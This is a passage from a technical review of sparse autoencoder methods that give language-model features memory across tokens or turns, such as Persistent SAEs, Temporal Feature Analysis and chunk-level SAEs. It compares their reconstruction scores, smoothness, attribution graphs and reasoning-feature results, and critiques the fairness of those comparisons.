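However, the coefficients are poor estimates of how long features actually persist. In standard SAEs, typical persistence at a lag of 64 tokens is still about a quarter of its value at a lag of 1. Over the same distance, the state of a feature with a coefficient of 0.918 falls to less than 1%. The state decays exponentially, while empirical persistence decays roughly as a power law, which has a much longer tail. The coefficients can therefore be used to rank features from fast to slow, but not to calculate how many tokens a subject lasts.

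### Reconstruction and the size of the state

The Persistent SAE explains 0.93 of the variance on Pythia and 0.73 on Gemma, within 0.01 of the plain BatchTopK SAE on both models. In the earlier version of the paper, the Gemma score was 0.66, compared with 0.72 for BatchTopK, so the Gemma result may be sensitive to details of training or evaluation.

The comparison may be unfair because the sparsity limit applies only to new activations, while the decoder uses the full state, which also contains what is left of earlier ones. The state averages about 475 non-zero entries per token on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, compared with about 20 for a standard SAE. Combining 500 directions could make reconstruction more accurate even if the features are no better, and a code with 500 non-zero entries is harder for people to read.

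Luo and colleagues tested this by letting every decoder read only the largest entries for each token.

| | Non-zero entries | FVE, 20 largest | FVE, 40 largest | FVE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 19.0 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 19.3 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Pythia, T-SAE | 19.1 | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Pythia, Persistent SAE | 475.5 | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
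| Gemma, BatchTopK | 19.7 | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 19.9 | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 19.9 | 0.681 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Gemma, Persistent SAE | 559.5 | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 |

The 80 largest entries give the same score as the full state on both models, which answers most of the objection, so hundreds of entries contribute practically nothing. Many of them are tiny remainders that still count as non-zero. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 0.13 keeps about a billionth of its state after ten tokens.

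On Gemma, the Persistent SAE reconstructs less well than standard SAEs when each uses 20 entries, so the claim that it matches them at the same number of entries is too strong. It scores 0.689, compared with 0.717 for BatchTopK and 0.694 for the Matryoshka SAE, and it needs about 40 entries to match BatchTopK's score with 20. On Pythia, the gap at 20 entries is only 0.008.

The test is also imperfect. Cutting the Persistent SAE's state to 20 entries puts it at a disadvantage, because it never trained with that limit. But it also has advantages, since each remaining entry still combines activations from many tokens, and it has slightly more new activations per token than the others (about 22.5, compared with 19 to 20). Its memory brings no clear gain in reconstruction, which fits the earlier finding that past activations could remove less than 1% of a standard SAE's remaining error. Any argument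 for the Persistent SAE therefore has to be based on how it organises the features.

### Smoothness by construction

The slow features look very steady. Their states score 0.047 on Pythia and 0.034 on Gemma for smoothness, where lower is smoother. The T-SAE's high-level features scored 0.09 and 0.10 in the original experiments.

But the recurrence guarantees much of this. Rearranging the equation gives

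$$h_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)} = (1 - \lambda_j)\,(a_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)})$$

so a coefficient of 0.9 shrinks every jump to a tenth of the difference between the new activation and the old state. Any signal would come out smooth, including random noise. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report scores for the activations before averaging.

| | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slow features, state | 0.047 | 0.034 |
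| Slow features, activation | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast features, state | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast features, activation | 0.215 | 0.202 |

The slow features' activations are as abrupt as the fast features' on Pythia, and more abrupt on Gemma. On Gemma, averaging reduces the slow features' score to 13% of its original value. Multiplying the score by $1 - \lambda$ would give the same reduction at $\lambda = 0.87$, well within the range listed for that model's slow features. The smoothness score is therefore not evidence that the encoder has learned to detect lasting content steadily.

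Luo and colleagues reply, correctly, that the T-SAE's high-level features are also smooth by design, since the contrastive loss rewards smoothness. But that loss works by changing what the encoder produces for each token, and it can fail to make features smooth, as the retrained T-SAE on Pythia may show. The Persistent SAE's averaging can't fail in this way, so the smoothness of its features is less informative. The agreement with empirical persistence and a comparison with averaging applied without retraining the encoder are both better replies.

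### Moving averages added after training

If averaging explains the whole effect, applying the same recurrence to the activations of a trained BatchTopK SAE should reproduce it. Luo and colleagues tried this on Gemma, leaving the encoder unchanged. Some versions used one fixed coefficient for all features, while others learned a separate coefficient for each feature. The table shows the versions with a newly fitted decoder.

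The last two columns show how well a probe identifies the subject of a token's text. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a token from the right subject above one from another subject, so 0.5 is chance. The 1% column uses the features with the highest coefficients where the coefficients are learned, and random features otherwise.

| | FVE | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
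| BatchTopK, no averaging | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Fixed coefficient of 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Only the Persistent SAE both reconstructs well and concentrates information about the subject in a small group of features. When the coefficients were learned on a fixed encoder, reconstruction stayed as good, but the slowest features identified the subject hardly better than guessing. Training the encoder together with the coefficients therefore changes what the features detect, and the slow features are not just an average of ordinary ones.

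However, the added coefficients were fitted on only 890,000 tokens, repeated three times, while the Persistent SAE trained on about 500 million. More data might improve the added coefficients, although a fixed encoder limits how much.

A simple moving average of an existing SAE's features, with a coefficient of 0.9, is the best way to identify a passage's subject when all features are available. Its AUC is 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE, and it takes less compute. Averaging ruins the reconstruction, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify passages. The Persistent SAE is more useful to someone who wants a short list of features to inspect.

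### What changes compared with a fixed division

Changing the share of high-level features in the T-SAE of Bhalla and colleagues requires retraining. The Persistent SAE instead ranks all its features from fast to slow, so a user can choose any cutoff after training. Luo and colleagues chose 1% of the dictionary, or about 164 features. When they widened the group in steps to 80%, the separation between subjects faded gradually, so there is no natural cutoff.

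A percentage cut-off for slow features also hides differences between models. The half-lives of the features listed as slow are about 3 to 8 tokens for Gemma and 0.7 to 2 tokens for Pythia. A cut-off in tokens would make comparisons between models more meaningful.

The cap on half-lives, the sequence length and the sparsity limit are also chosen before training. The cap is 693 tokens, far longer than the half-lives of the listed features, so it probably matters little in practice. The sequence length of 256 tokens matters more, because retaining information from before the start of a sequence can't improve reconstruction. A feature for the subject of a whole book therefore has no advantage in training over one for the subject of a page. The sparsity limit affects how useful a feature's memory is.

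*TA-SAE* applies the same idea to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. It also learns a persistence coefficient for each feature, but uses it to set how strongly to penalise changes in the feature between neighbouring steps. The penalty is meant to keep features from changing meaning during the process, and to keep a concept from moving from one feature to another. Because this kind of penalty acts on the features themselves, it avoids the problem of a smooth state that hides abrupt activations.

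The Persistent SAE's recurrence is deliberately simple, with no links between features. Luo and colleagues tested whether such links would help by repeating their correction experiment on a standard BatchTopK SAE, this time letting each past activation also contribute along the directions of eight other features. Choosing features that often activate near each other helped only slightly more than choosing random features with equally similar directions, while choosing the eight features with the most similar directions helped more. They conclude that the useful past information lies mainly along each feature's own direction, which supports having one coefficient per feature, at least for reconstruction.

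The fixed coefficient is a more serious limitation. It is the same in the middle of a passage as at a change of subject, and because activations are never negative, the encoder can't clear an outdated state. The cosmology feature with a coefficient of 0.918 would take 27 tokens to fall to a tenth of its value after the subject changes.

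## Separating what context predicts from what is new

A Persistent SAE carries each feature forward at one fixed rate, even when the topic has just changed. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), from Lubana and colleagues, instead estimates at every token how much of the hidden state the earlier text predicts. An attention layer computes the predicted part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse code represents the rest. The conference version of their paper calls the method a Temporal SAE, but it is different from Bhalla and colleagues' T-SAE.

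### From one hidden state to two codes

TFA uses a single dictionary $D$, whose columns are the feature directions, for both encoding and decoding. It first gives every hidden state a dense encoding, $e_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x_t)$. The attention layer compares the current encoding with the earlier ones and gives each earlier token $s$ a weight $a_{ts}$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For one attention head, the predicted code is

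$$z^{p}_t = c_t \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\, V e_s$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and $c_t$ is the number that makes the result fit the current hidden state best. TFA then subtracts the reconstruction $D z^{p}_t$ and passes the remainder to a standard SAE encoder, which produces the novel code:

$$z^{n}_t = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z^{p}_t)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = D\,(z^{p}_t + z^{n}_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK. Training minimises the error of $\hat{x}_t$, and the sparsity limit applies only to the novel code. The predicted code can have thousands of non-zero entries, some of them negative.

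The term "predicted" is slightly too strong, because the current hidden state determines both the weights and the scale, much as it did in the projection test described earlier.

The method keeps the standard SAE's assumption that codes are independent across tokens, but applies it only to the novel codes, so the full codes of neighbouring tokens can be as similar as the text requires. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel codes may not be independent either.

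### The photosynthesis sentence

In the earlier example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", suppose that every word's hidden state is $3p$, where $p$ is the direction for plant biology, plus a direction of the word's own. The hidden state at "convert" is then $3p + v$, where $v$ is that word's own direction. If attention weights the seven earlier words equally, the average of their hidden states is $3p$ plus one seventh of the sum of their own directions.

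| Token | Hidden state | Predicted part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Photosynthesis", with no earlier text | $3p + s$ | 0 | $3p + s$ |
| "convert" | $3p + v$ | $2.95p$ + 0.14 of each earlier word | $v$ + small leftovers |
| "plants", repeated later, with all attention on its first use | $3p + u$ | $3p + u$ | 0 |

At "convert", one active feature for $v$ reduces the squared error to 0.14. A standard SAE with separate topic and word features would need two.

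The example also shows why the predicted part tends to change slowly, even though no loss compares adjacent codes. Averaging keeps what the earlier words share and dilutes what is specific to each, and adding one more word hardly changes the average. Under the same assumptions, the predicted parts at "convert" and "sunlight" have a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the hidden states.

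But the predicted part isn't guaranteed to change slowly, because the attention weights can change completely from one token to the next. In the last row, the attention layer retrieves an earlier "plants" and puts the word itself in the predicted part. This lowers the loss because the novel code needs one fewer active feature.

TFA's division between old and new information differs from the T-SAE's division between high-level and low-level features. A T-SAE's topic feature belongs to the same group on every token. In TFA, the topic of plant biology is in the novel code when the text introduces it and in the predicted code afterwards. Word-specific content can also be in either code, depending on whether the word has appeared before. TFA's division only partly matches the one between meaning and grammar.

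Luo and colleagues object that TFA, like the T-SAE, imposes a predefined partition. TFA does separate the two codes in advance, but they share one dictionary. When Lubana and colleagues trained TFA on Gemma-2-2B, about 2,000 dictionary elements took part in the predicted code, and the novel code mainly used the remaining 8,000. Established and newly introduced content therefore seem to use mostly different directions. In a preliminary test, dividing the dictionary in advance gave a slightly lower loss.

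### What each part contributes

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three standard SAEs (ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) on a billion tokens from the Pile. They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-2B, the main text also gives layer 15, but the appendix gives layer 12. The table shows the FVE on Gemma.

| | BatchTopK SAE | TFA | TFA, predicted part only | TFA, novel part only | Attention layer trained without a novel code |
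|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Web text | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Computer code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

TFA reconstructs as well as the best standard SAE. This is a modest result for a method that can use thousands of additional entries.

The predicted part supplies 74 to 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues attribute this gap to the predicted part changing slowly, since variance captures changes from token to token. But a slow signal that differed between documents would still add to the variance. I think some of the gap comes from the average component of the hidden states, which is usually large but doesn't count toward the variance because it is the same for every token. An attention layer can copy this component from any earlier token, so it would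 count as predictable from context while carrying no information about the text.

The last column suggests that the context could explain more. When the attention layer had to explain the hidden state alone, it reached 0.29 to 0.40, about twice what the predicted part explains in the full model. The two codes can explain some of the same content in the hidden state, so how much each one explains depends on training.

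Early in training, the novel code does most of the reconstruction because reconstructing is easier than predicting. After a chaotic phase, the predicted code normally takes over. In some runs the novel code suddenly took over again, which made the predicted code useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest a loss with two terms, one that trains the predicted code to reconstruct the hidden state by itself and one that trains the novel code to reconstruct only the remainder. This would give the word "novel" a firmer meaning, because the novel code could no longer take over what the context can supply.

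### Slow information and event boundaries

On short stories of up to 100 tokens, TFA's two codes separate slow from fast information much better than standard SAEs do. The table adds these codes to Lubana and colleagues' comparison of standard SAEs with the slow and fast components of the hidden states.

| | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| TFA, novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
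| TFA, predicted code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

They then asked GPT-5 to write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event, such as a scene under the night sky that turns into a computer program, and to label the events. They subtracted the average code from each token's code, then computed the cosine similarity for every pair of tokens. Subtracting the average removes any constant component, so the objection about FVE doesn't apply here.

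In Lubana and colleagues' conference version, BatchTopK codes have an average similarity of 0.12 for tokens from the same event and 0.01 for tokens from different events. For one of TFA's codes, the values are 0.56 and −0.04. The paper labels this the novel code, but its text describes high similarity within events as a property of the predicted code, so the labels are probably swapped. Clusters of predicted codes also roughly followed the events in a story, while clusters from standard SAEs grouped tokens by word, such as many instances of "and".

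The same pattern appeared in conversations. Lubana and colleagues applied the trained methods to the chat version of Gemma and plotted the codes from 1,000 conversations on a two-dimensional map. Only the predicted codes cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. They also followed a much straighter path through a conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much the path twisted, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the direct similarities.

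All these comparisons lack an important baseline, a running average of a standard SAE's features, which would show how much the learned attention adds. Any average over earlier tokens will change slowly, follow a straighter path and be similar within an event. Averaging also cancels noise, so the same problem applies to Lubana and colleagues' finding that the predicted codes held up best when they added random noise to the hidden states. In the tests of Persistent SAEs, a running average of a standard SAE's features did well at identifying subjects.

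### Garden-path sentences

"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence, one that leads the reader to parse it incorrectly at first. Clustering diagrams of several such sentences grouped the words by the misleading reading when they used standard SAE codes, and by the correct reading when they used predicted codes.

In a larger test, Lubana and colleagues used 50 garden-path sentences from GPT-5 and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, the verb and the object, and compared the averages. They reasoned that a model must keep every possible reading open until it reaches the object. They therefore expected verb-subject similarity to be about the same in both kinds of sentence, and lower than verb-object similarity.

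Each cell below gives the values that Lubana and colleagues report for the two kinds of sentence, with the lower value first.

| | Verb and subject | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.26 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.96 |
| TopK SAE | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| TFA, novel code | −0.06 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.52 |
| TFA, predicted code | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.85 |

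Only the predicted code has nearly the same verb–subject similarity in both kinds of sentence. However, every code places the verb closer to the object than to the subject, so by this measure the standard SAEs' codes do not reflect the misleading reading.

Whether the predicted code should stay the same here is also debatable. After "The sailors", a reader already knows that "man" is a verb, while after "The old" it looks like a noun. A code that tracked the grammar so far could reasonably differ between the two. The predicted code's stability might mean that it holds both readings, as Lubana and colleagues believe, or that it contains little about the grammar of "man". Training a probe on each code to predict the word's part of speech would help decide between these explanations.

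### Changing the model's behaviour

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predicted code affects what the language model does. They placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and generated a 500-token random walk between neighbouring squares. The model had to learn the grid from the walk, since the grid could not have been in its training data. A two-dimensional plot of the predicted codes clearly reproduced the grid, while a plot of the other codes did so only partly.

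They then replaced part of the last token's representation with the one for a different square and checked whether the model predicted that square's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine squares with the predicted code and for none with the standard SAEs. Two of the four also responded to the novel code. The test is small and succeeded less than half the time, but the other TFA experiments only describe similarities between codes.

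### Size and sparsity

Luo and colleagues retrained TFA with a dictionary of 16,384 features to compare it with their Persistent SAE. TFA's attention layer alone has about 1.07 billion parameters, whereas the persistence coefficients in Persistent SAE add 16 thousand. The attention operates on codes instead of the shorter hidden states, so its parameter count corresponds to four square matrices with 16,384 rows each. When applied to Pythia-160M, TFA is more than six times as large as the model it is meant to explain.

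The attention layer may not need to be this large. Lubana and colleagues report similar reconstruction after reducing its internal dimensions, though they did not pursue this further. The full-size layer would have roughly 400 million parameters with their dictionary of about 10,000 elements.

The sparsity results are harder to interpret. They come from the test described earlier, in which Luo and colleagues limited how many entries each decoder could read.

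| | Non-zero entries | FVE, 20 largest | FVE, 320 largest | FVE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TFA | 2,660.5 | 0.238 | 0.703 | 0.913 |
| Pythia, Persistent SAE | 475.5 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Gemma, TFA | 3,677.5 | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.623 |
| Gemma, Persistent SAE | 559.5 | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The drop from 0.913 to 0.238 on Pythia is a fair result if the goal is to account for a hidden state with 20 features, but it is a poor measure of whether TFA works as intended, because the predicted code is dense by design. Its thousands of small entries may add up to a useful vector or cancel each other out, so removing most of them can introduce errors that the full code doesn't have. Because the 20 are chosen from both codes together, large predicted entries can also displace the novel features that a person would read. Luo and colleagues leave TFA out of their main comparison because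 standard SAE measures aren't directly comparable for it.

The scores with all entries are more informative because TFA then works as intended. On Pythia, TFA scores only 0.018 below Luo and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE. On Gemma, it scores 0.106 below, and density cannot explain that gap. This gap conflicts with the results of Lubana and colleagues, whose TFA matched BatchTopK on the same model.

Each team tested its own method against a rival, so neither comparison is neutral. Luo and colleagues gave TFA half as many training tokens, used the same learning rate for it as for their other SAEs, and chose TopK for the novel code, although that option had made training unstable on Llama. The two evaluations also used different texts. Any of these could have lowered the score, so 0.623 is weak evidence that TFA can't score higher. Luo and colleagues also found that the Persistent SAE's slow features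 separated four exam subjects more clearly than TFA's predicted code did, but they showed this on a single sequence of joined sentences.

The loss of sparsity makes the predicted code, the part meant to be stable, harder for a person to interpret. The usual labelling tools work on the novel code, where Lubana and colleagues show features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. The predicted code has no such short list of features, although it is simpler than its thousands of entries suggest. In the texts they examined, the predicted codes varied along only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel codes. Naming the predicted code's directions would make it much easier to use.

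## One sparse code for a whole span of text

Another way to get a steady code is to compute only one for a whole span. An SAE that encodes the average hidden state of a paragraph or chat message produces a single short list of features, so the code cannot change from one token to the next. TFA's predicted code also averages over earlier tokens, but it needs thousands of entries, while the code for a span can stay sparse.

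As in TFA, averaging keeps what the tokens share and dilutes the rest. If each of the eleven words in the photosynthesis sentence has the hidden state $3p$ plus a direction of its own, the topic's share of the squared length rises from 90% for one word to 99% for the average. But averaging weakens repeated details less than unique ones. A comma direction that appears on a tenth of the tokens keeps a tenth of its strength in the average, no matter how long the span is.

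### Conversation turns

Der and colleagues average over one turn of a chat, which is everything the user or the assistant writes before the other replies. Their SAE is otherwise an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, 128 of them active on average. They trained it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the assistant's turns from a large collection of real chats. This gave 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens for a per-token SAE on the same data.

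The two SAEs are poor substitutes for each other. Der and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the input, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE scores 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than returning zero. The per-token SAE scores 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages.

To compare the features, Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each one and summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as tone, intent and audience. Claude then judged which SAE's feature descriptions covered the summary more completely, and the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. But averaging weakens the unusual details that make a text easiest to recognise. When Claude had to use the descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the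 per-token features that had the highest peaks.

The coverage result depends somewhat on the judge. The turn-averaged win rate ranged from 49.1% to 83.1% across four judging setups, though Der and colleagues reject the lowest figure because that setup gave nearly random answers. The descriptions were also based on different material. The model that wrote them saw whole turns for turn-averaged features, but for per-token features it saw individual tokens marked with their activations, which encourages descriptions of words. Cosine similarity between descriptions and summary entries, which requires no judge, was 0.663 for the turn-averaged SAE and 0.647 for summed per-token features.

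In one example, the assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE has an active feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token SAE has no active feature about the error. The turn-averaged SAE's feature may respond to the mistake itself, or only to a kind of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong. Running that SAE on a correct answer would help tell these apart.

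Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the dictionary must reconstruct the turn's average and the whole dictionary must reconstruct each token. Its errors are 0.116 and 0.167, close to those of the two specialised SAEs. It produces a code for every token, so it retains information about position. But its feature lists did much worse on coverage and won only 31.5% of comparisons.

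### Tracing an output back to earlier turns

Fewer codes also make it easier to trace causes. An attribution graph links features in earlier layers to the later features and outputs that they influence. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph across four layers can have 128,000 nodes if it uses one node per feature and token, but about 5,000 if it uses one per feature and turn.

Der and colleagues calculate the influence of feature $A$ in one turn on feature $B$ in another as

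$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the first turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is $A$'s decoder direction. The gradient $g_t$ estimates how a small change to the hidden state at $t$ would affect $B$. For a turn-averaged SAE, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token, so the formula shows which turn mattered but not which words in it activated the feature. When Der and colleagues display a feature's top examples, they have to highlight every token equally.

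They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses, then complies and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and linked that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. In a per-token graph, the nonsense led back to the features "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The contrast is striking, but it comes from one conversation and a hand-trimmed graph.

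A more systematic test showed no such advantage. It used a system prompt of twelve paragraphs and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. With the turn-averaged SAE, the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for every question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, but the per-token SAE gave almost the same increases. The predicted influences also matched the effects of interventions somewhat less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones.

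### Steps of reasoning

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one code to each step of a written solution. An encoder, which starts as a copy of a small language model, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. Its final hidden state, rather than an average, becomes a non-negative sparse code. A decoder then receives the earlier text and this code, and must reproduce the current step word for word.

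Since the decoder already has access to the earlier text, the code needs to hold only what the step adds, and not, for example, a number copied from the previous line. To test this, Yang and colleagues decoded a step's code after a different problem and asked language models to rate how much the result repeated the original background. The scores ranged from 4.91 to 4.99, where 5 means no repetition. However, the judges were also instructed to give a high score to incoherent text that repeated nothing.

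Classifiers trained on the step codes predicted a step's length to within about two tokens, compared with about 26 for per-token SAE features on the same grade-school problems. This is expected because a code must contain the step's length to reproduce the step. The correctness results are more informative. On grade-school problems, accuracy was 79 to 81% with step codes and 74% with combined token codes. On a harder set, the token codes were slightly more accurate, at 87% compared with 83 to 86%.

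Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have partial information about whether a step is correct before they write it. Their design can't show this, because the encoder reads the finished step and training has made the encoder different from the original model. The codes are also not very sparse, with 16 to 29% of their entries active.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trains an SAE on the original model's hidden state at the delimiter token that ends each step, and finds features for checking earlier work and for switching to a new approach. This relies on the model storing a summary at the delimiter, much as it seems to do at full stops. The SAE will miss any behaviour that leaves no trace there, whereas averaging the hidden states over the step would include every token.

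### Three objectives for chunks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compare different training targets for the same kind of average. They take two neighbouring chunks $A$ and $B$ from a document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and run the language model on each one separately. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average hidden states and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ the SAE's output for input $\mu$. Leaving out the repair term for dead features, the loss of the Mean-Chunk SAE for one chunk is

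$$\mathcal{L}_{mean} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2$$

This is the turn-averaged SAE's objective, applied to ordinary text. The Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the other chunk's average, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cross} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_B) \rVert^2\Big)$$

Running the model separately on each chunk is essential. If the model processed $B$ straight after $A$, its attention layers could copy material from $A$ into $B$, and the SAE could predict one from the other without finding anything the texts have in common.

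The Joint-Chunk SAE has both tasks. It encodes $\mu_A$ once, reconstructs $\mu_A$ from the whole code, and predicts $\mu_B$ from the first half of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{joint} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}_{self}(\mu_A) \rVert^2}{b_{self}} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}_{partner}(\mu_A) \rVert^2}{b_{partner}}\right]$$

Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the average target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so reconstruction gets 80% of the weight. Like the T-SAE, this SAE divides its features in advance, but its first half is trained to predict another passage rather than to resemble the previous token's code.

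### Why predicting a neighbour removes wording

Suppose two neighbouring passages are about plant biology. One keeps using the word "plants" and the other "crops", so that $\mu_A = 3p + 0.5u$ and $\mu_B = 3p + 0.5v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the directions of the two words.

| Output for passage $A$ | Error for Mean-Chunk (target $\mu_A$) | Error for Cross-Chunk (target $\mu_B$) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only, $3p$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
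| Topic and wording, $3p + 0.5u$ | 0 | 0.50 |

Including the word lowers Mean-Chunk's error but doubles Cross-Chunk's. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of all the neighbours such a passage could have. A detail that doesn't help predict the neighbour doesn't change that average, and describing it would use up one of the limited active features.

Some wording, however, tends to continue into the next passage, such as a person's name, the language of the text and the semicolons in a program, so Cross-Chunk benefits from keeping it. Like the T-SAE, Cross-Chunk selects for information that persists, but over a longer distance.

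Blended features also remain possible, because the loss constrains only the output. For example, one feature could be active on passages that say "plants" and another on passages that say "crops". If both added $3p$, they would predict equally well, even though the two passages would share no active features.

Neighbouring passages have a lot in common. As a reference, Wang and colleagues trained a network without any sparsity limit, and it explained 68% of the variance in the neighbours' averages. The Joint-Chunk SAE explained 67%.

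### Results against BatchTopK and the T-SAE

Wang and colleagues trained all five SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens from the Pile. Each SAE has 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per code. The table compares the token-level SAEs with a chunk-level SAE on each measure.

| | BatchTopK | T-SAE | Chunk-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level features | 17.2% | 16.8% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
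| Passage retrieval, Recall@5 | below 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Backtracking found without cue words | under 5% | under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Reasoning generalisation | 46.6% | 25.9% | 59.2–64.0% (Joint-Chunk, $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 1.5) |
| Nearest papers from the same field | 66.7% | 67.8% | 70.6% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Field of later papers identified from earlier ones | 74.5% | 74.4% | 77.4% (Cross-Chunk) |
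| Separation between fields (silhouette score) | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.100 (Cross-Chunk) |

For the first row, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary, and a language model read ten texts that strongly activate each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a meaning or function and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the match.

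The retrieval test measures how well a passage's code identifies another passage from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages share few words. Recall@5 is how often the right passage is among the five candidates with the most similar codes, which would happen less than 1% of the time by chance. This test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, so an advantage here is expected. The rows on scientific papers are a more independent test, and Cross-Chunk's gains over the T-SAE there are only about 3 percentage points. Cross-Chunk also had the highest accuracy, 82.9%, when a probe trained on older papers was used to predict the field of papers from 2023 or later.

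These gains come from predicting the neighbour, not from averaging alone. On papers, Mean-Chunk, which only averages, scored 66.6%, 73.6% and 0.068 in the last three rows of the table, below both token-level SAEs.

The reasoning tests cover five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking (changing a plan after an obstacle). For each relation, Wang and colleagues chose one feature per SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceed. The T-SAE's features were best at finding the relations in the original texts, but they failed when a language model rewrote backtracking passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan.

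Reasoning generalisation is the average of two rates: how often a feature fires when the reasoning is present without the cue words, and how often it stays silent when the cue words are present without the reasoning. A feature that fired at random would score 50%. The T-SAE's score of 25.9% means that its features fired 48 percentage points more often on passages with only the cue words than on passages with only the reasoning. For BatchTopK, the difference was 7 points. At least in this version, the T-SAE's reasoning features still depended on individual words despite the consistency loss.

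Mean-Chunk also had the highest steering score. Wang and colleagues added each feature's decoder direction to the hidden state at every token, and a judge rated whether the text moved towards the feature's description and remained coherent.

### How fair the comparison is

The T-SAE in this comparison is Wang and colleagues' own version, not the one that Bhalla and colleagues trained. It uses a temperature of 0.1 in the contrastive loss, where the published formula has none, and gives less weight to reconstruction.

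The choice of negatives may matter even more. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle their pairs of tokens, so nearly all negatives come from other texts. Wang and colleagues compare every pair with all others in a batch of 32,000 tokens, and their description suggests that the batch contains whole chunks of text. A typical token would then have about 350 negatives from its own passage, or 1% of the total. If those have a similarity of 0.5 and all others 0, then at a temperature of 0.1 the loss directs 62% of its push away from negatives at that 1%. The loss would train the high-level features to distinguish tokens from the same passage, which is nearly the opposite of their purpose. This could explain some of the T-SAE's poor scores, but nobody has tested it.

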